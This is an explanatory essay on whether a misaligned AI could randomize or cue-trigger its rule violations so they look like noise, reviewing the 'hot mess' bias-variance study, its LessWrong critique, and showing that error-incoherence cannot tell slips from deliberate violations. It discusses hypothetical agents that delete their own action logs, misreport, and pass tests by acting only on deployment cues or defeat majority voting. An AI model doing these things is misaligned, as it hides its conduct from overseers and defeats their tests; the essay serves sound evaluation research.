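# Could a strategically misaligned AI deliberately randomize its behavior to look noisy?

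## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools to open files, run code and send messages. Agents don't behave the same way every time, and the people who check them for safety have to decide what an occasional bad run means. Suppose an agent's nightly job is to remove duplicate entries from a customer database. Its developers run it 100 times with the same instructions on the same copy of the data. In 99 runs it removes the duplicates and stops, but in one it also deletes the log of its own actions. Nobody asked it to do that, and the developers would need that log to find out what else the agent had been doing.

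The deletion may be a *slip*, an error that serves none of the system's aims. For example, the agent may have mistaken the log for a leftover temporary file. Or it may be a *violation*, a purposeful breach of rules that a person or system ought to follow. A *randomized violation* is one that the agent commits with some probability, whatever the circumstances. For example, the log interferes with one of the agent's goals, so the agent deletes it in about one run in a hundred, chosen independently of anything about the run. A *triggered violation* happens only when some cue is present. Perhaps the clock on one machine showed a public holiday, the agent took that as a sign that nobody was checking, and the developers never thought to compare clocks. In all three cases, the developers see one bad run in a hundred.

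Ordinary testing turns up cases like this. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They repeated the job 312 times under fixed settings, 52 times for each of six pairings of agent and model. In ten runs, the finished program broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores of all 312, so breaking the rules helped. But the scores don't show that any agent broke the rules deliberately, since an agent that used the extra data by mistake would have gained from it too. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka make no claim about intent.

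### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one unusual pick near the start can change the rest of a long piece of work.

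The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so every run should produce the same text, but in practice the outputs vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a model answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

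The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. On a shared server, that order depends on the load, which is the number of requests the machine is handling at that moment. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that the load no longer mattered, all thousand texts came out identical. The original setup was therefore not strictly random, but it looked random to a user who could not see the load. In the same way, a triggered violation looks random to an observer who cannot see the cue that triggers it.

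Agents also act in surroundings that change. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One strong agent solved about 78% of its tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% of them all ten times. They examined three possible reasons, which were chance during the run, ambiguous instructions, and the agent choosing a different plan each time. In one experiment they changed only cosmetic details of the agent's surroundings, and one of the three models they tested became significantly less reliable. Two runs that an observer counts as the same task may therefore differ in a date or a file name. Usually the difference has no effect or causes a slip, but it could also be a cue for the agent to behave differently.

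### Scheming

Explaining the deleted log as a randomized or triggered violation assumes that the model is *scheming*, that is, pursuing an aim its developers did not intend and hiding this from them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a report on joint work with the evaluation group Apollo Research, compares a schemer to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence. To an outside observer, a trader who does this well looks as law-abiding as an honest one, and more successful.

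*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) separates three claims that the word combines. An AI system may have goals that diverge from those of humans. It may tend to pursue them on its own initiative. It may also know that they diverge from what people intended, and use subterfuge for that reason. The claim about knowledge requires the most of the system. Deliberate noise would require even more, because the system would also need some grasp of how an inspector (whoever checks behavior at a cost, such as an auditor, a monitor or an evaluator) tells error from intent.

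None of this requires consciousness or real desires. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that it is enough for a system to behave as if it reasoned strategically. They cite the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. Human engineers designed that deceit, but Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody did. Researchers who wanted to weed out fast-replicating digital organisms checked replication rates during particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast everywhere except in those episodes.

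Developers fear scheming because a misaligned system would have reason to do it with almost any aim. The system will usually achieve more of its aim if nobody notices and corrects it, so *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) calls scheming a "convergent strategy". A system that could evade detection well enough might end up outside anyone's control, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) centers its definition of the risk on that danger. Scheming is also hard to correct. Engineers normally train a model until the unwanted behavior disappears, but as OpenAI points out, scheming may disappear either because the model dropped the aim or because it learned to conceal it better, and the two look the same from outside.

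### Bias and variance

Suppose a person who weighs 150 pounds steps on two bathroom scales, four times each. One scale shows 152 every time. The other shows 152, 148, 152, 148. After averaging, the steady scale is still 2 pounds out, while the jumpy one is exactly right. *Bias* is the part of the error that remains after averaging many runs of the same task. *Variance* is the part that comes from runs of the same task differing from one another. Statisticians square the errors, so that readings above and below the truth do not cancel, and the two parts then add up exactly:

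average squared error = bias² + variance

Both scales have an average squared error of 4. The steady scale's error is all bias (2² + 0), and the jumpy scale's is all variance (0 + 4).

Most instruments have both bias and noise. An NBC New York report on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Noise* illustrates noise with a scale that reads 2 pounds too high one day, 1 pound too low the next, and 3 pounds too high the day after. Those errors average 1⅓ pounds too high, so the scale is also biased. Its average squared error is 4.67, of which bias accounts for 1.78 and variance for 2.89, or about 62% of the total.

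For an AI model, the equivalent of repeated weighings is running one fixed model on the same task many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) interprets a high share of variance in the model's errors as incoherence, the opposite of steadily pursuing a wrong aim. Bias in this sense doesn't by itself imply that the model has a wrong aim. A model that never learned some fact may give the same wrong answer every time without having any aim, like the scale that always shows 152.

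### Mixed strategies

Randomizing looks pointless for someone choosing alone. If one road to work takes 20 minutes and another takes 30, tossing a fair coin between them gives an average of 25, and no weighted coin beats always taking the shorter road. Game theory adds an opponent to the problem. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophical paper on whether randomized behavior is ever rational, names game theory among the best-known sources of arguments that it can be.

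The standard illustration is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them together. If the pennies match, Even takes both. If they differ, Odd does. Suppose Odd shows tails 60% of the time. Once Even notices, Even can show tails in every round, winning 60% of them and losing 40%, for an average gain of a fifth of a penny per round. Even can profit from any such bias. Odd can prevent this by showing each face half the time, in an order that Even cannot predict. Even then averages zero with any strategy. A rule like Odd's, which chooses among actions with set probabilities, is called a *mixed strategy*. Odd's choices now look like those of someone with no plan, even though Odd is playing as well as the game allows.

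An inspector wants to look exactly when a violation happens, and an inspectee (the person, firm or AI system under inspection) wants to commit one exactly when nobody is looking, so they are in much the same position as Even and Odd. But Odd gains by being hard to predict before the pennies are on the table, while an agent that deletes a log and hopes its developers will blame an error wants a good excuse after they have found the deletion. Kovařík and colleagues have this second benefit in mind when they warn that a strategic system might favor misbehavior that could pass for an honest mistake. Whether unpredictable timing helps with that excuse depends on what honest mistakes look like in the system concerned.

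### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a schemer would want to randomize depends on what it gains from a violation, what it loses if someone catches it, and what else it could do instead. If it did randomize, an observer's chance of noticing would depend on what the observer records and how many runs there are to compare.

The answers can differ in either direction. A schemer that can recognize when nobody is checking may not need to randomize, even if observers would have no defense against a schemer that did. Another might gain a lot by randomizing but do it so badly that a statistician quickly finds the pattern.

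The two questions were mixed together in early 2026 in the discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique of the Hägele study on the forum LessWrong. A commenter defending the study wrote that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it will consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Another commenter reasoned that a capable system with a wrong objective knows the best action and takes it, unless randomizing does at least as well. Both claims are about what a schemer would do, and so was one objection to them, that randomizing is often the best play and the measure would therefore class a perfect player of a mixed strategy as heavily incoherent. The critique's author made a different point, that deceptive schemers could look incoherent but friendly for as long as they are being measured. That point is about what an observer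 sees, and it could be true even if no schemer ever had a reason to randomize.

Most of the disagreement about motive is over the "unless" in the second comment. Whether randomizing does at least as well depends on whether there is an inspector, what the inspector can see, and whether the system has a better basis for choosing than chance.

### What depends on the answer

Developers who mistake an accidental error for scheming may shelve a useful system. The opposite mistake will lead them to release a system that works against them, with a test report that says it is safe. Their explanation of the error also affects how much they should trust a clean test report.

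Kovařík and colleagues show this with an imaginary coding assistant. Its developers think there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. They run 1,000 tests and will release it for 10,000 uses only if it never writes insecure code in the tests. Suppose a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on a random 1% of tasks. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. The tests would be just as good at catching an assistant that wrote insecure code by mistake 1% of the time.

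It stops being good once the assistant chooses the rate. An assistant that expects a thousand tests and wants to pass them all has no reason to choose 1%. And if it acts on a cue that appears only in real use, it passes every test, just as a well-aligned assistant would, so the odds stay even after any number of clean tests.

The same distinction affects whether a precaution works. With the database agent, the developers could have five copies do the job each night and carry out only the changes that most of them propose. That would stop nearly every error that occurs in one run in a hundred. It would also stop a randomized violation, provided each copy makes its own random draw. But if the copies act on a cue such as a public holiday, all five see it on the same night and propose deleting the log, so the majority vote would not prevent the deletion.

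## What has been measured in the errors of AI models

A majority vote among copies of an agent can remove only the errors that differ from copy to copy. Hägele and colleagues measured what share of error is of this kind in several language models, in experiments they ran in the summer of 2025 and published early in 2026. They wanted to learn whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing an aim nobody intended or by being "a hot mess" whose actions don't further any aim.

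### The theory behind the study

The phrase comes from a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the study. He argued that smarter entities tend to be less coherent, meaning that their behavior is harder to explain as the pursuit of a single goal. This challenges the common assumption that a misaligned superintelligence would direct everything it does toward one wrong goal. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he takes an entity's effective capability to be roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. He also thinks harms like industrial accidents or misinformation are more likely than a takeover by one misaligned system.

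The evidence was a small survey. Four people each listed one kind of entity (AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, or institutions such as companies and governments), for a total of 60. Five other people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entries that ranked high for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence, and the pattern held separately for living creatures, AI models and organizations.

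The survey recorded the impressions of only eleven people, and its question about coherence combined two things, how well an entity's behavior fits a single fixed goal and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Sohl-Dickstein had placed a thermostat among the most coherent things. A thermostat seems single-minded because it can do only one thing, so the survey may mostly have found that intelligent entities do many things.

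### How the study splits an error

The later study replaces impressions with a calculation. For each question, the researchers run one fixed model many times and compute the bias and the variance of its answers. Then they add up over all the questions:

error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

At 0, the model makes the same error every time. At 1, its errors vanish when the runs are averaged.

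Coding tasks are the simplest case. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that each pass or fail, and the study scores a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose a model's code passes one test in 24 of 30 runs. The average squared error is 0.2, made up of 0.04 from bias² and 0.16 from variance, so error-incoherence is 0.8. If the code passes a harder test in only 6 of 30 runs, the error is 0.8, bias² is 0.64 and variance is again 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.2. For the two tests together, error-incoherence is 0.32 rather than 0.5, the average of the two values, because the harder test contributes more of the error.

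Multiple-choice questions need a different formula. In the main version of the experiment, the commercial models gave a probability for each option. The study scores these forecasts by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Let y(c) be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, let f(c) be the model's probability for option c in one run, and let avg mean the average over runs. Then

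avg[−Σ y(c) log f(c)] = KL(y ‖ f̄) + avg[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

(The equation as printed in the paper lacks the minus sign.) KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log(p(c)/q(c)). The central forecast f̄ is a geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithm of each option's probability over the runs, undoing the logarithm, and rescaling so the results add up to 1. The first term on the right takes the place of bias², since it measures how far the central forecast is from the truth. The second takes the place of variance, since it measures how far single runs stray from the central forecast.

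Suppose a model answering a two-option question gives the right answer a probability of 90% in half its runs and 10% in the other half. Its central forecast is then 50-50. With natural logarithms, its average error is 1.20, of which 0.69 is bias and 0.51 is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.42. A model that gave each option 50% in every run would have a smaller error of 0.69, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence would be 0. A model that was confident in the same wrong answer in every run would also score 0. Hägele and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of scoring errors and found similar patterns.

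Statistics textbooks usually apply this kind of split to training, to describe how much models would disagree if they were trained repeatedly on different samples of data or from different random starts. The study cites work by Bui, Savova and Wang in which models of identical accuracy could disagree on 70% of individual predictions, depending on the random seed. For the language models they test, Hägele and colleagues instead average over repeated runs of the same finished model, without retraining it.

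This choice affects what counts as bias. If bad luck in training gives a model an odd aim that it pursues in every run, its behavior would count as variance when compared with retrained copies, because they would lack the aim, but as bias when compared across reruns of the same model. For scheming, rerunning is the better comparison, since developers release one model and need to know what that one will do.

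The runs were not always exact repeats. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers put sample questions and answers before the real question, using ten different sets of samples with three runs each. If the samples affected a model's answer, the researchers counted the difference as variance, along with differences due to chance.

### The tasks and the models

| Task | What the model does | What counts as right | Repetition |
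|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | The correct option | 30 runs per question |
| MMLU | Answers general-knowledge questions, 5,700 in all | The correct option | 30 runs per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 real software problems | Code that passes every unit test | 30 runs per problem |
| Model-written safety questions | Says how it would act, for instance if people wanted to shut it down | The answer labeled as safe | 30 runs per question |
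| Synthetic optimizer | Moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function | The lowest point | 4,096 starting points |

The commercial models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. To study the effect of model size, the researchers used versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and checked the results on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. All of these models are now old. Their successors are far more capable and can work alone for much longer than the hour the study allowed for each coding task, so applying its results to current agents requires some extrapolation.

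Thirty runs were enough for stable totals over a whole set of questions, but may not be enough for a single question. The agent in the earlier example deleted its log in one run out of a hundred. If the chance of deletion is 1% in each run, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will include no deletions.

### Longer reasoning

The models in the study write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the average length of that reasoning, divided them into groups of equal size, and computed error-incoherence for each group. It rose with length on every kind of task. On SWE-bench, where they measured length by the number of actions the agent took, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest increase, while o4-mini started higher and increased less. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence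 at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones got more questions right.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty may drive this. A commenter under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* called the result "trivially obvious", arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and that mistakes are variance. But many mistakes are not variance, and the formula does not force error-incoherence to rise with difficulty. In the unit-test example, the harder test had the lower error-incoherence because the code failed it so consistently.

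To hold difficulty constant, the researchers also compared runs of the same question, splitting them at the median length or, for the coding tasks, at the median number of actions. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its error-incoherence was much higher.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that correlation but suggests a different explanation for it. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can end at any of them. Longer runs would then scatter more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. I see nothing in the experiment that rules this out, and the same explanation seems possible for coding, since a longer series of edits can end in more different programs.

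Giving a model a larger reasoning budget through the provider's settings, however, improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves. To look for signs of this, they counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and higher counts went with higher error-incoherence on MMLU, so it is still unclear why larger budgets help.

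The safety questions are the most relevant to scheming. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every run. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable. A model that had a stable goal of staying switched on, and admitted it, would have given the same answer each time. But these questions measure only what a model reports about itself, and a scheming model would have reason to answer falsely.

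### Larger models

Model size had no such uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower bias and variance on MMLU. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. As a result, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend was noisy. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, points out that for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

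Hägele and colleagues found a clearer rise with size in variance's share of the error when they trained small models themselves. They wrote an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function, and recorded 20,000 of its paths. Then they trained models of between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict its next step, digit by digit, much as a language model predicts the next token. Each trained model took 2,048 steps of its own from each starting point. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but the bias fell faster. The researchers conclude that these models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

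In this experiment, however, the variance came from differences in the starting point. The models always chose the most likely token, so a second run from the same starting point would have followed the same path.

RobertM also objects to the interpretation of the bias. The smallest models lost the path partway and stalled, which counts as bias, but they stalled because they could not do the task, so their bias is not evidence of what a model is inclined to pursue. David Johnston, who defended the study in the comments, still took the faster fall in bias as some evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence was.

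The two sides also disagreed about how to summarize the results on model size. RobertM called it selective to stress that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". Sohl-Dickstein replied that incoherence rose robustly with size in two of three settings. But those two were the survey and the synthetic optimizer, and the results for the third, which used actual language models, were mixed. This gives little reason to expect larger language models to err less consistently, and in their revised summary the authors describe the relationship between size and incoherence as inconsistent.

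### Averaging several answers

The researchers also tested how much averaging answers helps. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, averaged the probabilities in batches of E answers, and compared ten separate batches of each size, up to E = 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same, as expected from theory. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, for example, error-incoherence is 0.8 for single answers. Averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence to 0.5, and averaging sixteen reduces error-incoherence to 0.2.

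Someone can average sixteen forecasts, but an agent acting in the world can rarely use this remedy in full, because it often can't undo one attempt, such as deleting a database, before making the next.

### Accidents or aims

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing goals it wasn't trained to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

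They give two reasons for expecting such failures. Small deviations pile up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. A language model is also a system in which each state leads to the next, with no built-in goal, so making it pursue one steadily takes considerable effort. RobertM answered the second point with a passage by the model Claude Opus 4.5, which observed that systems able to write grammatical English are as rare among all possible systems as those that pursue goals steadily, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that nearly every useful property takes hard work to produce. This leaves open whether training will produce the steady pursuit of goals before it produces the right goals.

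Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it learns to tamper with the tests, the error comes from the second gap. They believe their own tasks had almost none of this second gap. Where it exists, they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve, because better training would shrink every error except the one in the objective. They therefore recommend more work on badly chosen objectives and on models that exploit them.

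The researchers also name a limit that matters a great deal for scheming. Bias is the distance from a target, so measuring it requires knowing the right answer beforehand. Exam questions and unit tests provide that answer, but a hidden aim does not. When the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could no longer tell how much of the error was bias. They could still measure how much the replies differed from each other, and these differences generally grew with longer reasoning.

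### The dispute on LessWrong

One of the main complaints in RobertM's critique, posted on February 4, 2026, is that a ratio doesn't measure how large the errors are. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to think it won't coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

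Sohl-Dickstein accepted the description of the broken model but thought the other one would be a much better position to be in. If it pursued a wrong goal, that goal would probably vary between copies and over time. This is somewhat reassuring about plans that need many copies to work together for weeks, but less so about harm that one run can do alone, such as deleting a log.

Critics also objected to the word "incoherence", the original paper's name for its ratio, because readers took it to mean muddled thinking. One of the study's authors conceded that the name had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein called parts of the accompanying blog post sloppy and apologized. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" for industrial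 accidents instead of "evidence". A later post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even the renamed measure combines failures with different causes.

The author who conceded the point about the name also mentioned that the study does not measure whether the errors within a single run are related. Suppose an agent deletes its log, removes the backup and then reports that both are intact. Those three errors fit one purpose, even if the agent makes them in only one run of 30. Error-incoherence compares different runs, so it would not reveal the connection.

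RobertM's complaint that the study "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers bears most directly on deliberate noise. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer's failures show up as bias. Johnston expected a capable system with a wrong objective to act consistently unless randomizing served it at least as well. Johnston started from a long-standing worry in AI safety that, as models improve, their capabilities will carry over to new situations better than their good aims will. Johnston also considered a model that picks a new objective at random and pursues it competently, but judged this unstable, reasoning that if the model lost track of yesterday's objective, it would choose another today and its projects would come to nothing.

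Johnston's example of consistent failure was an agent that learned to run to the right in a video game when it was supposed to collect a coin. If good aims carry over to new situations as well as ability does, there is no reason to expect failures to be this consistent, and errors might be random or depend on unimportant details. High variance with low bias would then be evidence against the worry that ability carries over but good aims do not. Johnston did not put much weight on the study's results, though, and thought they could fairly be summarized as "extremely weak evidence" that confusion will be a more common failure than scheming in far stronger systems.

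A commenter replied to Johnston that perfect players of many games do randomize. The commenter added that variety can have a purpose even without an opponent, for example when a writer wants a model to produce different ideas.

Part of this disagreement arises because Sohl-Dickstein is describing the outcome a schemer achieves, while the commenter is describing the moves a player makes. A good poker player who bluffs unpredictably may still win on most evenings, so the winnings per evening will be fairly steady even though the individual bluffs vary a lot. The study scores each run separately against a known answer, so a system that broke a rule at random in a small share of its runs would get a high error-incoherence, even if it gained steadily from doing so.

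## Why a slip and a randomized violation get the same score

That error-incoherence would depend on how often the system breaks the rule. Hägele and colleagues do not work through this case, but the value can be derived from their formula in a few lines.

Suppose a system does the right thing in most runs of a task, but with probability e the outcome is off by a fixed amount d. Over many runs the average outcome is off by ed, so

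bias² = e²d²

A bad run lies (1 − e)d away from that average, and a good run lies ed away from it. Squaring these distances and weighting them by how often each kind of run happens gives

variance = e(1 − e)²d² + (1 − e)e²d² = e(1 − e)d²

The two parts add up to a total error of ed², and therefore

error-incoherence = e(1 − e)d² / ed² = 1 − e

For the database agent, a run counts as 0 if the log survives and 1 if the agent deletes it. If the agent deletes the log in 1% of runs, the total error is 0.01, bias² is 0.0001 and variance is 0.0099, so error-incoherence is 0.99. The calculation depends on how often the agent deletes the log, not why, so the result is 0.99 whether the agent mistakes the log for a temporary file or deletes it to hide what it has been doing.

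The size of the error, d, cancels out. The score rises as the bad outcome becomes rarer, from 0.5 when half the runs go wrong to 0.999 when one in a thousand does. For a single unit test, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate, which is why code that passed in 24 of 30 runs scored 0.8. For a whole set of tests it is

1 − (sum of e²) / (sum of e)

where e is now the failure rate on each test. The coding scores therefore contain no information beyond how often the code failed each test.

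### Other ways of scoring the error

If an observer records only whether each answer is right or wrong, there are no distances to square. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* gives the standard definitions of bias and variance for this case. The system's main answer is the one it gives most often. Bias is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and variance is the share of runs that give a different answer. If e is below one half, the main answer is right, so bias is 0 and all of the error is variance.

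The arithmetic changes when the error rate is above one half. Suppose a model gets a two-option question wrong in 80% of runs. Its main answer is wrong, so bias is 1. The other 20% of runs are correct, so variance reduces the error from 1 to 0.8. Because variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others, its sum over a whole exam is not a share of the total error, and Hägele and colleagues do not calculate error-incoherence for this kind of scoring. Heskes (2025) proves in *Bias-variance decompositions* that no definition of bias and variance splits right-or-wrong error cleanly.

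The cross-entropy version, which Hägele and colleagues use for multiple-choice questions, also accounts for confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, always gives its choice a probability of 99%, and is wrong in 10% of runs. The loss is −log 0.99, or 0.010, in a good run and −log 0.01, or 4.605, in a bad one, for an average of 0.470. With two options, the central forecast is found by averaging the log odds of the right answer across runs. These are 4.595 in good runs and −4.595 in bad ones, so the average is 3.676, which corresponds to a probability of 97.5%. The bias is −log 0.975, or 0.025, and the remaining 0.445 is variance.

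With errors in 10% of runs, the three versions compare as follows.

| Scoring | Total error | Bias part | Variance part | Variance / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.900 |
| Right or wrong | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, 99% confidence | 0.470 | 0.025 | 0.445 | 0.947 |

The cross-entropy score doesn't follow the 1 − e rule exactly. If the same model errs in only 1% of runs, its score drops to 0.80, because the 1% probability it gives to other answers in its good runs counts as bias and is now a larger share of a smaller total error. A model that gives its chosen answer 100% would have an infinite error whenever it was wrong, so Hägele and colleagues shift every probability by about one part in a trillion. With errors in 10% of runs, such a model would score almost exactly 1. These details change the score by the same amount for a slip and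 for a randomized violation.

### Different causes with the same outcomes

All three versions start from how often each outcome occurs and which outcome is right. Heskes notes, while explaining a choice of notation, that what matters is the distribution over predictions, "not its origin". If two causes produce the same outcomes equally often, any score calculated from those frequencies must be the same for both. More runs would give a better estimate of e but wouldn't help identify the cause.

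When errors are rare, error-incoherence is nearly the same whether a model repeats one mistake or makes several different ones. Varied mistakes raise the score slightly because they partly cancel when averaged. Suppose a model gets a four-option question wrong in 1% of runs, and its answers are graded with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Error-incoherence is 0.990 if the model always picks the same wrong option, and 0.993 if it spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. The difference also isn't a reliable sign of intent. A confused model should make more varied mistakes than a model with an aim, but it may also repeat one, such as mistaking the same log for a temporary file every time.

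*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* lists causes that could contribute to the same score. An agent may lose track of a safety instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for information that would have revealed a danger. Or it may have all the relevant information and still do the harmful thing, because its values are wrong for that situation. A randomized violation would belong to this last group, which the post's author expects to be the smallest. The author has no data on the proportions, and proposes to separate the causes by changing what the agent reads and seeing which failures go away.

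### What stays the same between runs

A triggered violation can be measured as bias or variance, depending on whether the trigger stays in place when the researchers repeat the task.

Suppose an agent has 100 databases to clean, and only one contains payroll records. The agent deletes the log whenever a database contains such records. It therefore deletes the log in every run on that one database, so its error there is all bias, and it makes no errors on the other 99. Its error-incoherence over the whole set is 0. A second agent deletes the log in a random 1% of runs on every database. Over 30 runs of each task, both agents would delete about 30 logs out of 3,000, but the second agent's error-incoherence is 0.99.

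Now suppose the trigger is the date. The agent does its job every night for a year and deletes the log on each of eleven public holidays. If the developers treat the 365 nights as repeated runs of one task, they find an error rate of 3% and an error-incoherence of 0.97, even though anyone who knew the rule could predict all eleven deletions. If they instead set the clock to one of the holidays and ran the job 365 times, the error-incoherence would be 0. With the clock set to any other date, there would be no errors to score.

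The same thing could happen with the ten sets of sample questions that Hägele and colleagues put before each exam question. Imagine a model that answers wrongly whenever one particular set comes first. It gets 3 of the 30 runs wrong and scores 0.9 by squared error, exactly like a model that errs at random in a tenth of its runs. The variance of 0.09 can be split further:

variance = average variance within a set + variance between the averages of the sets

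For the model with the trigger, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.09. For the model that errs at random, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0 in the long run. Three random errors among 30 runs would all fall in the same set only about once in 400 times, so the original records could contain a strong hint of a trigger that the score leaves out. Hägele and colleagues do separate the two sources for the science questions, counting how many questions get a different answer on a simple rerun and how many get a different majority answer when the sample questions change. But they don't separate them in error-incoherence. On the safety questions, they sent an identical prompt all 30 times, so a model that reacted in a fixed way to the wording would show bias.

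Models react to details that shouldn't matter. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks to benchmark questions, or reworded them. Of the altered questions they checked, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Some of the variation in each model's results came from some questions being harder than others, and the rest came from answers to the same question flipping between right and wrong between versions. The flips made up about half of the variation for most of the open-weight models they tested, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

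Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once, so these figures include some chance variation, and they treat the figures as an upper limit on the effect of the wording. But they ran Claude at temperature zero, which removes most of the chance, so its flips probably come mainly from the changes in the text. A researcher who treated all the versions as reruns of one question would count every flip as variance, even when the model responds to a particular typo the same way every time. Nearly all such responses are presumably slips, but a typo that served as a cue for a violation would produce the same pattern.

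The researcher chooses what to hold fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation between answers to one question prediction noise, and allows it to include the effects of prompt formatting and even of the random seed used in training. Wang describes Hägele and colleagues' measure as the ratio of prediction noise to total noise, which is slightly inaccurate because the measure is a share of error. Wang's total noise is how much results differ between questions and between runs. A model that fails every question in every run has no total noise, but Hägele and colleagues would find a large error made up entirely of bias. The percentages in *Brittlebench* are also shares of the variation in results, not of the error, so they can't be compared directly with error-incoherence.

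### A few violations among many slips

So far each system has had only one kind of error. A real model that sometimes broke rules on purpose would also make ordinary mistakes, probably far more of them than deliberate violations.

Suppose a model slips in 10% of its runs on some task and commits a randomized violation in another 0.1%. If both kinds of error are equally large, the violations raise the error rate from 0.100 to 0.101 and lower error-incoherence from 0.900 to 0.899. A model with no violations and a slip rate of 10.1% would score the same. The change is also so small that measuring it would take a very large number of runs.

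A violation triggered by the task lowers the score more. If the model commits a violation in every run of one task out of 1,000 and makes the usual 10% of slips on the other 999, the overall share of violations is again one in a thousand, but error-incoherence drops to 0.891. That drop is about nine times as large, though it would still be easy to overlook in a single figure for the whole set.

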